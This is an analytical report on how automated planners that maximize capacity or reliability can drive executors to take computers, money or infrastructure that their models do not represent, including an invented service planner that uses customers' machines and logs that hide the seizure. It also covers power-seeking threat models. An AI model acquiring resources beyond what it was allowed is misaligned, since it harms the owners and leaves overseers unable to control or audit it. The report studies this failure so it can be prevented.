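# How plans that maximize capacity and reliability can take resources the planner's model does not represent

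## What a planner's model contains and how its plans reach the world

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a formal description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a measure of success, and searches for the sequence of actions that scores best. The field has worked on problems from logistics, factory control and spacecraft operation.

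The formal description is the planner's model, and it always leaves things out. The omissions start to matter once something carries out the plan. Suppose the model of a computing service tracks how many machines are at work and how much traffic they handle, but not who owns them. Carrying out a plan that scores well by adding machines may then mean taking computers that belong to someone else. Here, resource acquisition means gaining control of compute, money or infrastructure beyond what the system's owners assigned to it, and seizure means resource acquisition without the consent of the resource's owner. The argument for expecting seizure from such a planner draws on planning theory, research into the side effects of AI systems, and philosophical work about means that serve almost any end. Some of its steps follow from definitions and others rest on observation, but no known experiment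 isolates the whole chain from objective to seizure.

### The parts of a planning system

A model begins with state variables, which are the quantities and facts that it tracks and that actions can change. Planning papers often call them "fluents". One variable might hold a truck's location and another the fuel in its tank. In the textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso write that a state description needs enough detail for the decisions at hand but cannot be exhaustive. Every usable model omits nearly everything, so an omission is not in itself a defect.

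PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard planning notation. It dates from 1998, but its numeric part settled only with the version for the 2002 planning competition, which *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes. A number in that version is typically an attribute of an object, such as a truck's fuel level. The notation gives the number no fixed role, so it can represent a stock of a resource, a running score, an index or a counter, and nothing in the syntax marks it as a quantity of something a person might own.

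Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner may use it, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the variables. In Fox and Long's example, a vehicle can drive between two cities if it is at the starting point, a road open to it links the cities, and its tank holds enough fuel for the trip. The effects put the vehicle at its destination, lower its fuel level and raise a running total of fuel used. The model contains nothing else about driving, so it leaves out traffic and who owns the vehicle.

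The objective consists of a goal, which specifies what must be true at the end (truck in Paris, car in Rome), and an optional metric, which ranks the plans that reach the goal, for instance by lowest total fuel use. The planner searches by trying sequences of actions inside the model and comparing where they lead. With Fox and Long's numbers, the car has one route, through Berlin, which uses 70 units of fuel. The truck can go direct for 35 units or through Berlin for 80, so the best plan uses 105 units in total. The planner outputs this plan as an ordered sequence of three drive actions.

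A metric can only include quantities that the modeller has built into the actions. Fox and Long point out that a planner with this model can minimise fuel but not distance, because no variable records distance. Someone would have to add a distance variable and make the driving action increase it, which they call instrumenting a quantity. Similarly, if no variable records harm to a third party, two plans that differ only in that harm get the same score.

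### From the description to the thing described

So far the plan is only a list of action names with arguments, and an executor has to turn them into events. The executor may be a script, a lower-level planner, a language-model agent (a program in which a language model chooses and issues commands) or people with a work order.

Ghallab and colleagues distinguish descriptive models from operational models. The planner searches a descriptive model, which records what an action brings about. Execution also requires knowing how to perform the action in the current circumstances, which an operational model records. Their example is taking a book from a shelf. The plan only needs to represent where the book is, whether it is within reach and whether a hand is free. Actually taking the book requires finding room for the fingers, and perhaps standing on a chair because the stool is missing, or asking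 someone the descriptive model doesn't represent to move out of the way.

The split exists because detailed predictive models are hard to build, need information that nobody has at planning time, and take too much computation to search. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) describes the split as typical practice in AI research. Recent systems that learn their models from data divide the work in a similar way. In the terms of *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, an agent selects the actions, and tools determine how the agent acts on its environment. In each of these designs, an abstract action needs a refinement, a concrete course of action that implements it, and usually more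 than one is available.

The planner's model describes the world, but the executor acts on the world itself. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise define a side effect as any change in the real world that executing a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Because this definition refers to the world rather than the model, a plan can have side effects that its model does not predict.

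Klassen and colleagues list several ways this kind of problem can arise, including two that differ in what the model represents. The model may correctly predict that a robot will break a vase, while the person who wrote the goal never thought about vases. An algorithm could then use the model's prediction to avoid the damage, for example by preferring plans that change as few variables as possible. Or the model may have no vocabulary for the effect, so that nobody can directly write its avoidance into the goal, even if they see the damage coming. Klassen and colleagues present this as a position for planning researchers to take up and don't test it with an experiment, though the point about vocabulary hardly depends on one.

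### Resources as a means to almost any end

The AI safety literature approaches resources through instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without very careful design. The robot needs computation to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it would develop subgoals to get more of both. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, such systems would also have reason to make copies of themselves and spread them out, so that losing any one copy matters less. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained that space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that the system has no prior concern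 for whom it hurts in getting them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that certain instrumental values raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists backup systems and defences among the uses of extra matter, so an agent can have reason to acquire resources for security as well as for output. How far the thesis holds is disputed, and Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines the question using decision theory.

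The usual account assumes an agent that knows what resources are. Bostrom says that whether an agent recognises instrumental values depends on its intelligence. In Omohundro's example on Self-Aware Systems, the chess robot breaks into other people's machines after it "learns about the internet" and realises that running programs there could improve its chess. According to Arbital's encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence*, an agent needs no separate desire for resources, because the best route to its goal already runs through them, but it must understand that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more hardware. The article also describes one alternative that requires no such understanding, in which programmers add hardware, the system does better, and training reinforces whatever behaviour followed.

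### Two kinds of confinement

A planner might seem safe because its model does not represent the resources it could take. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, makes a similar argument in reply to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program searches a space that people have defined and that its goals have meaning only relative to that space, so more computing power could not lead it to strategies outside chess. The post grants that a program with a wider search space might well find the tactics Omohundro fears, as when an armed drone that has been taught chess kills its opponent, but it argues that the designers should not be surprised, because they made those tactics available to the program.

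This correctly describes the search, but it doesn't cover what happens when an executor carries out the resulting plan. A planner has *representational confinement* to a domain if its model has no terms for anything outside that domain. It has *causal confinement* to a domain if executing its plans changes nothing outside that domain.

The chess program searches positions and returns a move, which appears on a screen and affects only the game. A scheduler, a program that decides which machines run which jobs, searches states that consist of a few numbers and returns a line such as "add one machine". Its model contains no more of the outside world than the chess program's and may well be simpler, but an engineer has connected its output to software that starts real machines. When the scheduler returns that line, a computer somewhere stops its previous work, draws power and perhaps adds to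 a bill. Both programs have representational confinement, but only the chess program has causal confinement. The Utrecht argument covers programs that stay inside a narrow search space and programs whose designers have widened it. The scheduler fits neither description, because its search space is still narrow and it differs only in being connected to the machines.

A planner with a detailed model of the world economy can also have very little effect, if nobody carries out its plans. The comparison is an illustration, and one counterexample is enough to show that limits on what a planner's model represents do not necessarily limit what its plans affect. It does not measure how often plans cause damage outside what the model represents.

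### A planner for a computing service

Take a company that runs a computing service and uses a planner to decide how the service should grow. The example is invented, and simpler than any scheduler that a company would really use. The model has three state variables:

- `nodes`, the number of machines at work
- `throughput`, the number of requests the service handles per second
- `uptime`, the share of the time that the service is available

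`nodes` and `throughput` are capacity variables, which track how much work the service can do. `uptime` is a reliability variable, which tracks how dependably the service does that work.

There are three actions. `add_node` puts one more machine to work. `add_site` opens a further location with machines of its own, which raises `nodes` and also `uptime`, since the service can now survive the failure of a whole building. `move_load` shifts work from busy machines to idle ones and improves `throughput` or `uptime` without changing `nodes`. The objective ranks plans by `throughput` and `uptime`, more of either being better. In PDDL the first action could be as short as this:

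```
(:action add_node
  :parameters ()
  :effect (and (increase (nodes) 1)
               (increase (throughput) 100)))
```

The model doesn't represent ownership, so a state is the same whether a machine belongs to the company, a customer or a stranger. It doesn't include prices either, and no variable goes down when `nodes` goes up. Someone's permission could only have been represented as a precondition, and `add_node` has none. The people who run the service, and who can overrule the planner or switch it off, are not included among the variables or the causes of change.

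Making `nodes` a bare number also lets a plan call for more machines than the company owns. Soutchanski's *Automated Planning with Incomplete Open World Models* explains that classical planning assumes a finite list names all objects in advance and that only those objects can take part in actions. A model that listed the company's forty machines by name could therefore never yield a plan that uses a forty-first. A counter can go from 40 to 41 without reference to any particular machine, so the executor chooses the machine and thereby determines whose machine is used.

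The chess robot in Omohundro's argument seeks out computers because it has learned that they exist and that they would help. The service planner knows at most that more nodes would help, and it did not work this out, because its designer wrote into the effects of `add_node` that another node increases throughput. The model does not contain the fact that a node is a physical thing in somebody's building, or that using it can amount to taking it. If such a system's plans do end in seizure, the explanation must lie in an objective that scores higher numbers as better and an executor that has to find the machines, rather than in any reasoning about other people's property.

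## Why maximizing capacity or reliability favours adding more

In the service planner's model, every `add_node` raises the score, so 41 nodes beat 40, and there is no best plan as long as the planner can keep adding steps. This is partly because the model is crude. When a model describes what an extra machine actually contributes, the score sometimes stops rising quite early, but in other cases it keeps rising with every machine added.

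### Throughput and waiting time

A service can't handle more requests than it receives. Let D be the demand in requests per second, n the number of nodes and r the number of requests each node can handle per second. Throughput is then the smaller of D and n × r. With r = 100 and D = 4,000, each node up to the fortieth adds 100 requests per second and the forty-first adds nothing. A planner that maximizes throughput is indifferent between 40 nodes and 4,000, so even a price of one cent per node would make it stop at 40.

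Some work has no such ceiling. A laboratory that trains AI models or searches for mathematical proofs can use almost any amount of computation, so D stays above n × r for every n the planner could reach. The thousandth node then adds as much as the first. The planner adds nodes without limit if a node's output is worth more than its price, and adds none if it is worth less.

Fixed demand doesn't settle the matter either, because an objective may reward speed as well as volume. Suppose requests arrive at random, a dispatcher sends each one to a random node, and the time a node spends on a request varies randomly (exponentially, in the textbook case) around an average of 1/r seconds. Queueing theory then gives the average wait before a node starts on a request:

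W = D / (r × (n × r − D))

With the same demand of 4,000, the wait is 400 milliseconds at 41 nodes, 40 at 50 nodes, 10 at 80 nodes and about 1.1 at 400 nodes. Because the wait keeps falling without ever reaching zero, an objective that minimizes it always rewards adding another node, whereas an objective that counts requests stops rewarding new nodes at 40.

### Spare machines

Reliability has a similar shape. Let q be the probability that a node is down at a given moment, and assume that nodes fail independently and that one working node keeps the service up. All n nodes are down together with probability qⁿ, so availability is 1 − qⁿ. One more node adds

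(1 − qⁿ⁺¹) − (1 − qⁿ) = (1 − q)qⁿ

which shrinks quickly but is never zero as long as q lies strictly between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a planner values a year of full availability at 1,000,000, a node costs 50, and q = 0.01.

| Nodes | Availability | Value of the last node added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 990,000 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 99 |
| 4 | 0.99999999 | 0.99 |

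The third node brings in 99 and costs 50. The fourth would bring in 0.99 for the same cost, so the planner stops at three. If the modelled cost is zero, which can happen because nobody entered one, the fourth node and every node after it are worth adding.

For redundancy, cutting a tiny price to zero matters much more than cutting a large price to a tiny one. At a price of 0.000001 the planner still stops at six nodes, and each hundredfold cut in the price adds just one more. Redundancy alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to accumulate machines, unless the price is exactly zero. Waiting time responds more strongly, since a planner that weighs a fixed value per second of waiting against the price of nodes will multiply its spare capacity by ten when the price falls a hundredfold. The effect is stronger still for open-ended throughput, because nothing limits the number of nodes once the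 price falls below the value of a node's output.

Even at a price of zero, a program may stop adding nodes, although the formula always favours another. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 1 − 0.01ⁿ to exactly 1 at nine nodes. Further nodes leave the computed value unchanged, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines whether it adds them.

The assumption that one node is enough also fits only a lightly loaded service. A service with a demand of 4,000 needs forty working nodes to carry its full load. If it has exactly forty, all of them are up only about 67% of the time. With 41 nodes the chance that at least forty work is about 94%, with 42 it is 99.1%, and with 43 it is 99.9%. The throughput formula ignores failures, so its result stops increasing at forty nodes, but an uptime term still increases with each spare.

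### Failures that machines share

Machines in one building don't fail independently. A power cut stops all of them, and a faulty software update may do the same. Reliability engineers call these common-cause failures, and the standard simple way to model them is the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) describes the model as splitting a component's failures into independent ones and those caused by events that fail the whole group, with the beta factor β as the share caused by group events.

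Suppose 5% of node failures take down the whole site. Of the 0.01 probability that a given node is down, 0.0005 then comes from events that take every other node down too. The site's unavailability is roughly

0.0005 + 0.0095ⁿ

This gives 0.00059 with two nodes, 0.000501 with three and 0.00050001 with four. Adding more nodes never brings it below 0.0005. In money, the company loses about 500 a year to shared failures, and a fourth node at the site saves less than 1 a year.

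Adding a single node at an independent site reduces unavailability far more, from 0.000501 to about 0.000005, because the service now fails only when both sites are down. That reduction is worth roughly 496 a year, so the planner would pay the 50 for the node and up to about 446 more to open the site. If opening a site costs nothing extra, the best arrangement puts three nodes at three different sites, which gives the same figures as when failures are independent.

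Common-cause failure limits the value of adding more machines of the same kind in the same place, so a planner seeking more reliability has reason to add machines that share less with the ones already in use. According to *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear plant control, shared failures strike identical or similar components that do the same job in comparable conditions. Diversity reduces such failures but never eliminates them. Two sites that run the same software can still fail together because of it. In a model that includes this common cause, the probability of failure can go lower with two sites than with one, and a third site that runs different software can reduce it further.

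The strength of this pull depends on β, which is hard to know. Lagos and Ávila give 1% to 10% as the usual range for well-designed redundant equipment and call 5% realistic, with larger values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. For digital control systems in nuclear plants, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a scoring method in which the worst grade on all eight subfactors gives a β of 0.3, while the points for the best grades add up to 0.001. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers generally have a lot of information about a component's total failure rate but very little about how the failures divide between single and shared ones. In the service example, the first node at a second site is worth about 100 a year if β is 1% and about 990 if β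 is 10%. If opening the site costs 300, whether the plan includes it depends on the modeller's guess about β.

The hard floor is also a feature of the beta-factor model, not of shared failures in general. Lagos and Ávila describe an alternative, the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock disables each working component independently with probability p. One shock then disables all n nodes with probability pⁿ, which again falls towards zero as n grows, so another node in the same building still adds some reliability. Data on how often pairs of components fail together can't settle which model is right. Lagos and Ávila calibrated six models of shared failure to agree on that frequency, but at a β of 5%, in systems of thirty components, the first failure event disables 1.05 components on average in one model and 1.91 in another.

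### What one more unit of capacity is worth

Economists and operations researchers call the quantity in these calculations a shadow price. The shadow price of a constraint is the amount by which the best achievable score would rise if the constraint were loosened by one unit. Suppose the company is limited to 40 nodes, demand is 5,000 requests per second, and each extra request per second is worth 2 a year. One more node would let the service handle 100 more requests per second, so the shadow price of the limit is 200 a year per node. If the limit were 50 nodes, the service could meet all demand, so another node would add nothing and the shadow price would be zero.

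Software for linear programming (optimization in which the objective and the constraints are all linear) commonly reports shadow prices along with the solution. A planner can act on a positive shadow price only if its model contains an action that raises the limit. If the model has no action that changes the number of nodes, the planner produces the best plan for 40 nodes, and the shadow price of 200 is just useful information for whoever decides on next year's budget. If the model has such an action, such as `add_node`, the planner uses it whenever the shadow price exceeds the action's modelled price.

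The redundancy formula implies that, when nodes are free in the model, a limit on their number always has a positive shadow price, so the planner always gains from raising the limit. The shadow price is 99 at a limit of two nodes, 0.99 at three and 0.0099 at four. A planner scored only on throughput under fixed demand gains nothing from more nodes once it has enough to meet that demand.

Since the model doesn't record who owns a node, the shadow price is the same 200 wherever the extra node comes from.

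### Maximizing the probability of a bounded goal

The obvious fix is to give the planner a goal it can fully achieve, such as "handle 4,000 requests per second". This works in a model without probabilities, because once the planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, further actions gain nothing.

A bounded goal can become an unbounded objective when the planner's model includes probabilities. Bostrom argued this in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make a million paperclips. The AI is a Bayesian agent, meaning that it holds its beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence. Its evidence that the paperclips exist is always uncertain, so it would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed. It therefore continues to make paperclips,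 and it might build an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it could have miscounted.

The goal here is bounded, but the probability of achieving it can keep rising toward 1 without reaching it. If each attempt or check fails independently with probability q, the chance of success after n of them is 1 − qⁿ, as with spare machines. Bostrom's conclusion follows if the score is only the probability of success, some further action always raises that probability, and the score includes no penalty for that action. This does not establish whether an advanced AI would meet those conditions.

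Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example that he attributes to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An AI has the task of proving a mathematical conjecture. It searches for the plan with the highest probability of success, and that plan turns the whole Earth into computing resources, since leaving any of them to people would lower the probability. Turner stresses that no ill will is involved. His AI may predict quite correctly that people would object, and the prediction doesn't alter the ranking of plans because the objective contains no term for it. (The attribution is a little uncertain. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry on a version that consumes the solar system, says only that the idea possibly comes from Minsky.)

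Turner's example requires an AI of extraordinary ability, but planning researchers use the same objective, which they call MaxProb, for ordinary programs. It applies to Markov decision processes, models in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define it as maximizing the probability of reaching the goal while ignoring the costs of actions. This is useful when no plan is certain to succeed. Every plan then risks ending in a state from which the goal can't be reached, and if the model gives such states infinite cost, every plan has infinite expected cost and the planner can't use expected cost to rank them. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that MaxProb partly underlies the international competition for probabilistic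 planners, which scores entrants by how often they reach the goal.

MaxProb always has a solution in a finite model. If the model allows any number of free nodes, MaxProb has no solution, for the same reason as before, and a planner with a limit on plan length will tend to add nodes until it reaches that limit. This is an inference from the definitions, and neither paper reports planners that accumulate machines.

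### What stops the additions

Nothing above makes accumulation inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources could acquire instrumental value for a system, depending on the system and its constraints. The relevant constraints are fairly easy to identify for the formulas in this example.

A cost term stops the planner if the score trades cost against success. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who has an expensive concert ticket and remembers on the day that the concert is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there on time, while a cheap flight with a layover might not. The worst outcome is losing the ticket price, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice. Their formal version gives failure a finite penalty, and the planner gives up whenever the expected cost of reaching the goal equals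 or exceeds that penalty. The service planner that stops at three nodes makes the same kind of trade.

Including the cost in the model isn't enough, however. Kolobov and colleagues also define a version for cases where failure is infinitely bad, using the ascent of Everest as an example. In this version, the planner first maximizes the probability of success and uses cost only to choose among plans with equal probabilities. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lists this criterion among the standard ways to handle goals that no plan can guarantee. Under it, the price of 50 per node has almost no influence. Four nodes give a higher probability than three, so cost doesn't affect the choice between them, and the planner keeps adding nodes even though its model correctly counts them as a waste of money.

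The cost of electricity restrains a planner's choices only if the planner's score includes it. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never finished optimizing. That is a reasonable point about companies, but if the score leaves out the bill, the restraint comes only after people see the bill and step in. Engineers who study reliability usually include the cost of components. Lagos and Ávila, for example, vary the cost of replacing all components from a tenth of the cost of a system failure to ten times that cost.

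A short horizon also reduces the number of nodes the planner buys, because each node has less time to earn back its price. Over a year the planner buys three nodes. Over one week, full availability is worth about 19,200, the second node is worth 190 and the third 1.90, so the planner buys two. Over one hour it buys one. *Superintelligence 12* suggests more generally that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve make investment in infrastructure less attractive than direct work on the task. But a shorter horizon reduces the benefit of a node without making it negative. If nodes are free, the horizon limits the planner only by leaving it less time or fewer steps in which to add them.

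The remaining option is to set a threshold for success. Under this objective, which Steinmetz and colleagues call AtLeastProb, the planner must find a plan whose probability of success is at least θ, and it may stop searching once it has one. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses such thresholds in an example where an agent must reach each of its goals with probability at least 0.8 and avoid a moving obstacle on the way with probability at least 0.7. If the service planner needs an availability of 0.9999 and failures are independent, two nodes are enough and a third adds nothing to the score.

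Adding more of the same raises reliability only up to a limit, and a requirement above that limit pushes the planner towards something different. With a β of 5%, a single site can't exceed 0.9995, so the same requirement of 0.9999 now forces the planner to open a second site. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) gives a small example in which the planner has four actions, paint, inspect, ship and reject, and needs a success probability of 0.8. Extra paint steps raise the probability somewhat, but no plan gets past 0.7 until it includes inspection and lets later steps depend on the result.

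A threshold also does not rank the plans that meet it, so if two nodes are enough to reach 0.9999, a plan with two thousand is equally acceptable. According to IEET, Bostrom replied to the proposal of a 95% threshold that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95% in a way that people find intuitive. The formal definition partly supports him. In Steinmetz and colleagues' version, a policy that already achieves enough probability elsewhere may mark the remaining situations "don't care", which permits any applicable action there. It is easy to narrow the choice by asking for the plan that meets the threshold with the fewest resources, provided that the model correctly counts what each action uses. The report returns to thresholds and bounded objectives as remedies below.

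A fixed budget limits how many nodes a planner can add only if its model assigns a cost to adding them. Steinmetz and colleagues study planning with a budget from which each action's cost is deducted. When every action has a positive cost, each step reduces the remaining budget, so the plan has to end. If an `add_node` action has a modelled cost of zero, the planner can use it any number of times without reducing the budget.

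## How an abstract action turns into taking real resources

Suppose the service planner returns a plan with ten `add_node` actions. The executor then has to find ten machines. Planning theory describes this step precisely, so we can work out which facts about the machines the planner's guarantees cover.

### From a counter to particular machines

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) uses two descriptions of the same world, a high-level one for the planner to search and a low-level one with the detail that execution needs. A refinement mapping connects them by assigning each high-level action a low-level program that implements it, and each high-level variable a low-level condition that determines when the variable is true.

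The running example is a delivery service. The action `deliver` maps to a program with two steps, unloading the shipment and getting a signature, and the variable `Delivered` maps to the condition that both have happened. The action `takeRoute` maps to a looser program that takes any open road to an intermediate stop, then any open road from there to the destination. Whoever runs the program chooses the roads, and each choice is a refinement of the same `takeRoute` action.

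Variables in this framework are true or false, but `nodes` is a number. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) handles numbers by mapping a numeric variable to a count of the low-level objects that meet some condition. In its example, the variable is the number of blocks stacked above a block C, and an action that lifts a block off the stack lowers that number by one. The paper also proves a rule for actions that raise a count. Suppose the low-level action makes the condition true of one more object and leaves all other objects as they were. If the high-level description is what the paper calls a complete abstraction, then the high-level action adds exactly one to the count, whichever object it was.

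A mapping of this kind for the service planner, again invented, could look like this:

```
nodes     ->  the number of machines x with running(x)
add_node  ->  choose any machine x with usable(x) and not running(x);
              start the service on x
```

`nodes` goes up by one whichever machine the executor chooses. The definition of `usable` alone determines whose machine that can be. The engineer who writes the mapping may define it as "on the list of machines assigned to this service" or as "accepts a login from the company's network", and the planner's model can be identical in both cases. In the high-level language that Fang and colleagues use, the planner's model cannot represent a preference between machines, because the language has no terms for objects and its actions take no arguments.

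### What a sound abstraction guarantees

Banihashemi and colleagues define when a mapping is correct. Two states match if they agree on every high-level variable after translation. Two models match if their initial states match and every step preserves the match. This means that whenever a high-level action is possible in one model, its program can run in the other, and vice versa, and the resulting states match again. The high-level description is a sound abstraction if every model that fits the low-level description has a match that fits the high-level one.

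Their main theorem for planning follows from this. If the high-level description implies that a plan is executable and achieves a goal, then the low-level description implies that some refinement of the plan is executable and achieves the translated goal. They also prove that all refinements of a plan agree on every translated condition. An executor can therefore refine the actions one at a time, in order, without having to change an earlier choice. This typically reduces the search by a factor exponential in the length of the plan. For the service, this means the executor will never have a reason at a later step to reconsider whose machine it used for an earlier one.

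The guarantee covers only translated conditions. We can take any sound abstraction and add a new fact to its low-level description, `granted(x)`, which is true if the owner of machine x has agreed to this use of it. We assume that no action's preconditions and no other facts depend on `granted`. A match depends only on the high-level variables and which programs can run, and `granted` affects neither. Everything that matched before still matches, so the abstraction remains sound whether the owners have agreed in every case or in none.

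Banihashemi and colleagues also define a complete abstraction, in which the high-level description implies everything that the low-level one implies about high-level actions and conditions. Even a sound and complete abstraction can omit `granted`, because `granted` is not a high-level condition.

A planning model can leave out who owns a resource and still make definite predictions about using it. In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto give the example of a robot that picks up and places blocks. If the model omits whether a block is in the gripper, it can't predict whether the place action will move the block, because that depends on an earlier pickup that the abstract state doesn't record. They prove that if the model keeps every fact that any action's preconditions use, the simplified model of a deterministic system stays deterministic, and its predictions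 don't depend on how the system reached its current state. A computer that accepts a login will run the service whether or not its owner agreed, so the owner's consent isn't a precondition of any action, and a model can omit it and still meet this condition.

The test catches omissions that make plans fail. In another of their examples, a robot that empties a dishwasher has a model without exact shapes and positions, so it may try to pick up a plate while a spatula blocks every way of grasping it. That plan fails, so the designers can notice that the model is missing something. But when an executor starts the service on a stranger's machine, the plan works, so the test doesn't reveal that the model leaves out permission. If the machine requires a password that the executor doesn't have, permission becomes a real precondition, and leaving it out of the model makes plans fail.

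Soundness is stricter about whether actions can run. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that in a sound abstraction, an action's translated preconditions hold exactly when some refinement of the action can run. The service planner's `add_node` has no preconditions, so soundness requires that a usable machine always be left. If `usable` covers only the company's forty machines, the model allows a forty-first `add_node` that nobody can execute, and the abstraction is unsound. The engineer can fix this by adding the precondition `nodes < 40`. Widening `usable` to cover more machines also removes the error for plans short enough not to use them all up. Judged by whether the planner's plans can be executed, the wider mapping is better because it supports longer plans.

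A similar choice comes up when refinements of one action differ in a variable that the model tracks. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest either splitting the action into several or using more abstract variables. If the service model recorded who owns each node, splitting would replace `add_node` with actions such as `rent_node` and `borrow_node`. Using more abstract variables would restore soundness by removing ownership from the model. The paper does not discuss ownership, and either change would be harmless in most of its intended uses.

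The mapping also works in reverse. Banihashemi and colleagues propose observing an agent's low-level actions and translating them back into high-level ones, for example to explain its behaviour to a client or manager. Under certain conditions on the mapping, the translation is unique. For the service, it would be `add_node` wherever the machine came from, so a manager who read only that log could not tell that a machine had been seized.

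### Choosing in the agent's favour

A planner has to evaluate actions before their details are decided. Wolfe points out in *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* that earning a PhD may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key, so a planner reasons about larger ones, such as delivering a conference talk. A common way to evaluate these larger actions is angelic semantics, which Srivastava and colleagues take from Marthi, Russell and Wolfe.

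Angelic nondeterminism is named in contrast to demonic nondeterminism, in which the environment determines which of an action's possible outcomes occurs and the planner has to prepare for all of them. When nondeterminism is angelic, the agent determines the outcome as it acts, so the planner can count on whichever one it needs. Suppose the model in the blocks example omits the side from which the gripper approaches. After placing a block, the gripper may be to the left or right of it, but the robot decides which, so a plan can rely on the gripper being on the left.

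Formally, an abstract action stands for its reachable set, which contains every state that some refinement of the action can lead to. The reachable set of a two-action sequence contains every state that the second action can reach from any of the states the first can reach. According to the lecture slides *Automated Planning*, a sequence achieves the goal if its reachable set shares at least one state with the goal set.

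Suppose a service has 40 nodes, the goal is 41, and all its assigned machines are in use. The low-level states that `add_node` can reach might include one where the forty-first machine is rented and one where it belongs to a customer. Both satisfy the goal. If no rental is available, the plan still counts as a solution because the state with the customer's machine remains reachable. The choice is angelic only in that it serves the planner's objective, and the term implies nothing about how the executor treats anyone else.

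*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) studies robots that have to find a path through rooms with locked doors. It defines an abstract action as a set of concrete paths, such as all paths that stay inside region 2 until they end in region 3, and values the action by the lowest cost among those paths. Its method guarantees a plan whose cost is less than (1 + ε) times the optimum, where the user sets the tolerance ε. This guarantee requires that the planner, as it refines its plan, discard a path only if that path can't be better than another it keeps.

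Applied to the service, such a guarantee can force the planner to seize a customer's machine. Suppose that using a customer's machine costs 1, renting one costs 50, and no other machine is left. With ε = 0.5, a plan that adds one node must cost less than 1.5, which rules out renting. If the engineer has left customers' machines out of the set of options, the rental is the cheapest option and satisfies the same guarantee. Applying a guarantee about robot paths to machines is an illustration, but the reasoning requires only a set of options, their costs and a guarantee of staying near the minimum.

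A planner could instead treat the executor's choice as demonic and accept only plans that are acceptable under every refinement. Srivastava and colleagues explain why planners can't do this in general. A kitchen robot would have to consider every way dishes might break and scatter each time it moved its arm, because its abstract model leaves out the movement's speed and path. Applying the demonic reading to consent alone would be manageable, but the model would first need a variable for consent.

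Ideally, a model used for top-down planning also has the *downward refinement property*: whenever an abstract plan solves the problem in the model, some refinement of it solves the problem in reality. Plans that count as solutions under angelic semantics have this property automatically, as long as the reachable sets are correct. The property only requires that a working refinement exists, so one that uses a customer's machine satisfies it as well as any other. Many practical systems do without the property. According to *Automated Planning*, the typical implementation finds a plan using a simplified, optimistic description of the actions, checks whether a working refinement exists, and starts again if there isn't one. In such a system, whether the executor ends up with someone else's machine can depend on how hard it looks for a refinement before reporting failure.

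### Four ways to add a node

The service has 36 nodes, and the plan requires ten more. Four kinds of machine could serve as a node. All figures here are invented.

- **Assigned pool.** The company has assigned the service forty machines, so four are left. Using them acquires nothing.
- **Rental.** A cloud provider rents out machines and charges the company's account. The provider consents. The company has set a limit of 250 on the account, enough for five machines, and spending beyond it without approval would be taking the company's money.
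- **Another team's machines.** A different team in the company has three idle machines on the same network. The company owns them but has assigned them elsewhere, so using them is resource acquisition. Whether it is also seizure depends on who may consent on the company's behalf.
- **Customers' machines.** The company's support staff have a stored login for twenty customer machines, which the customers gave them for repairs. Nobody agreed to let the service run there, so this is seizure.

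| Kind of machine | Number free | Charge to the service, each | Minutes to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned pool | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rental | 5 | 50 | 8 |
| Another team's | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Customers' | 20 | 1 | 5 |

The service can start using the other team's machines quickly because they are already on, and it uses them for free because the other team pays for them. When the service uses a customer's machine, it pays only for some network traffic, since the customer pays for the electricity.

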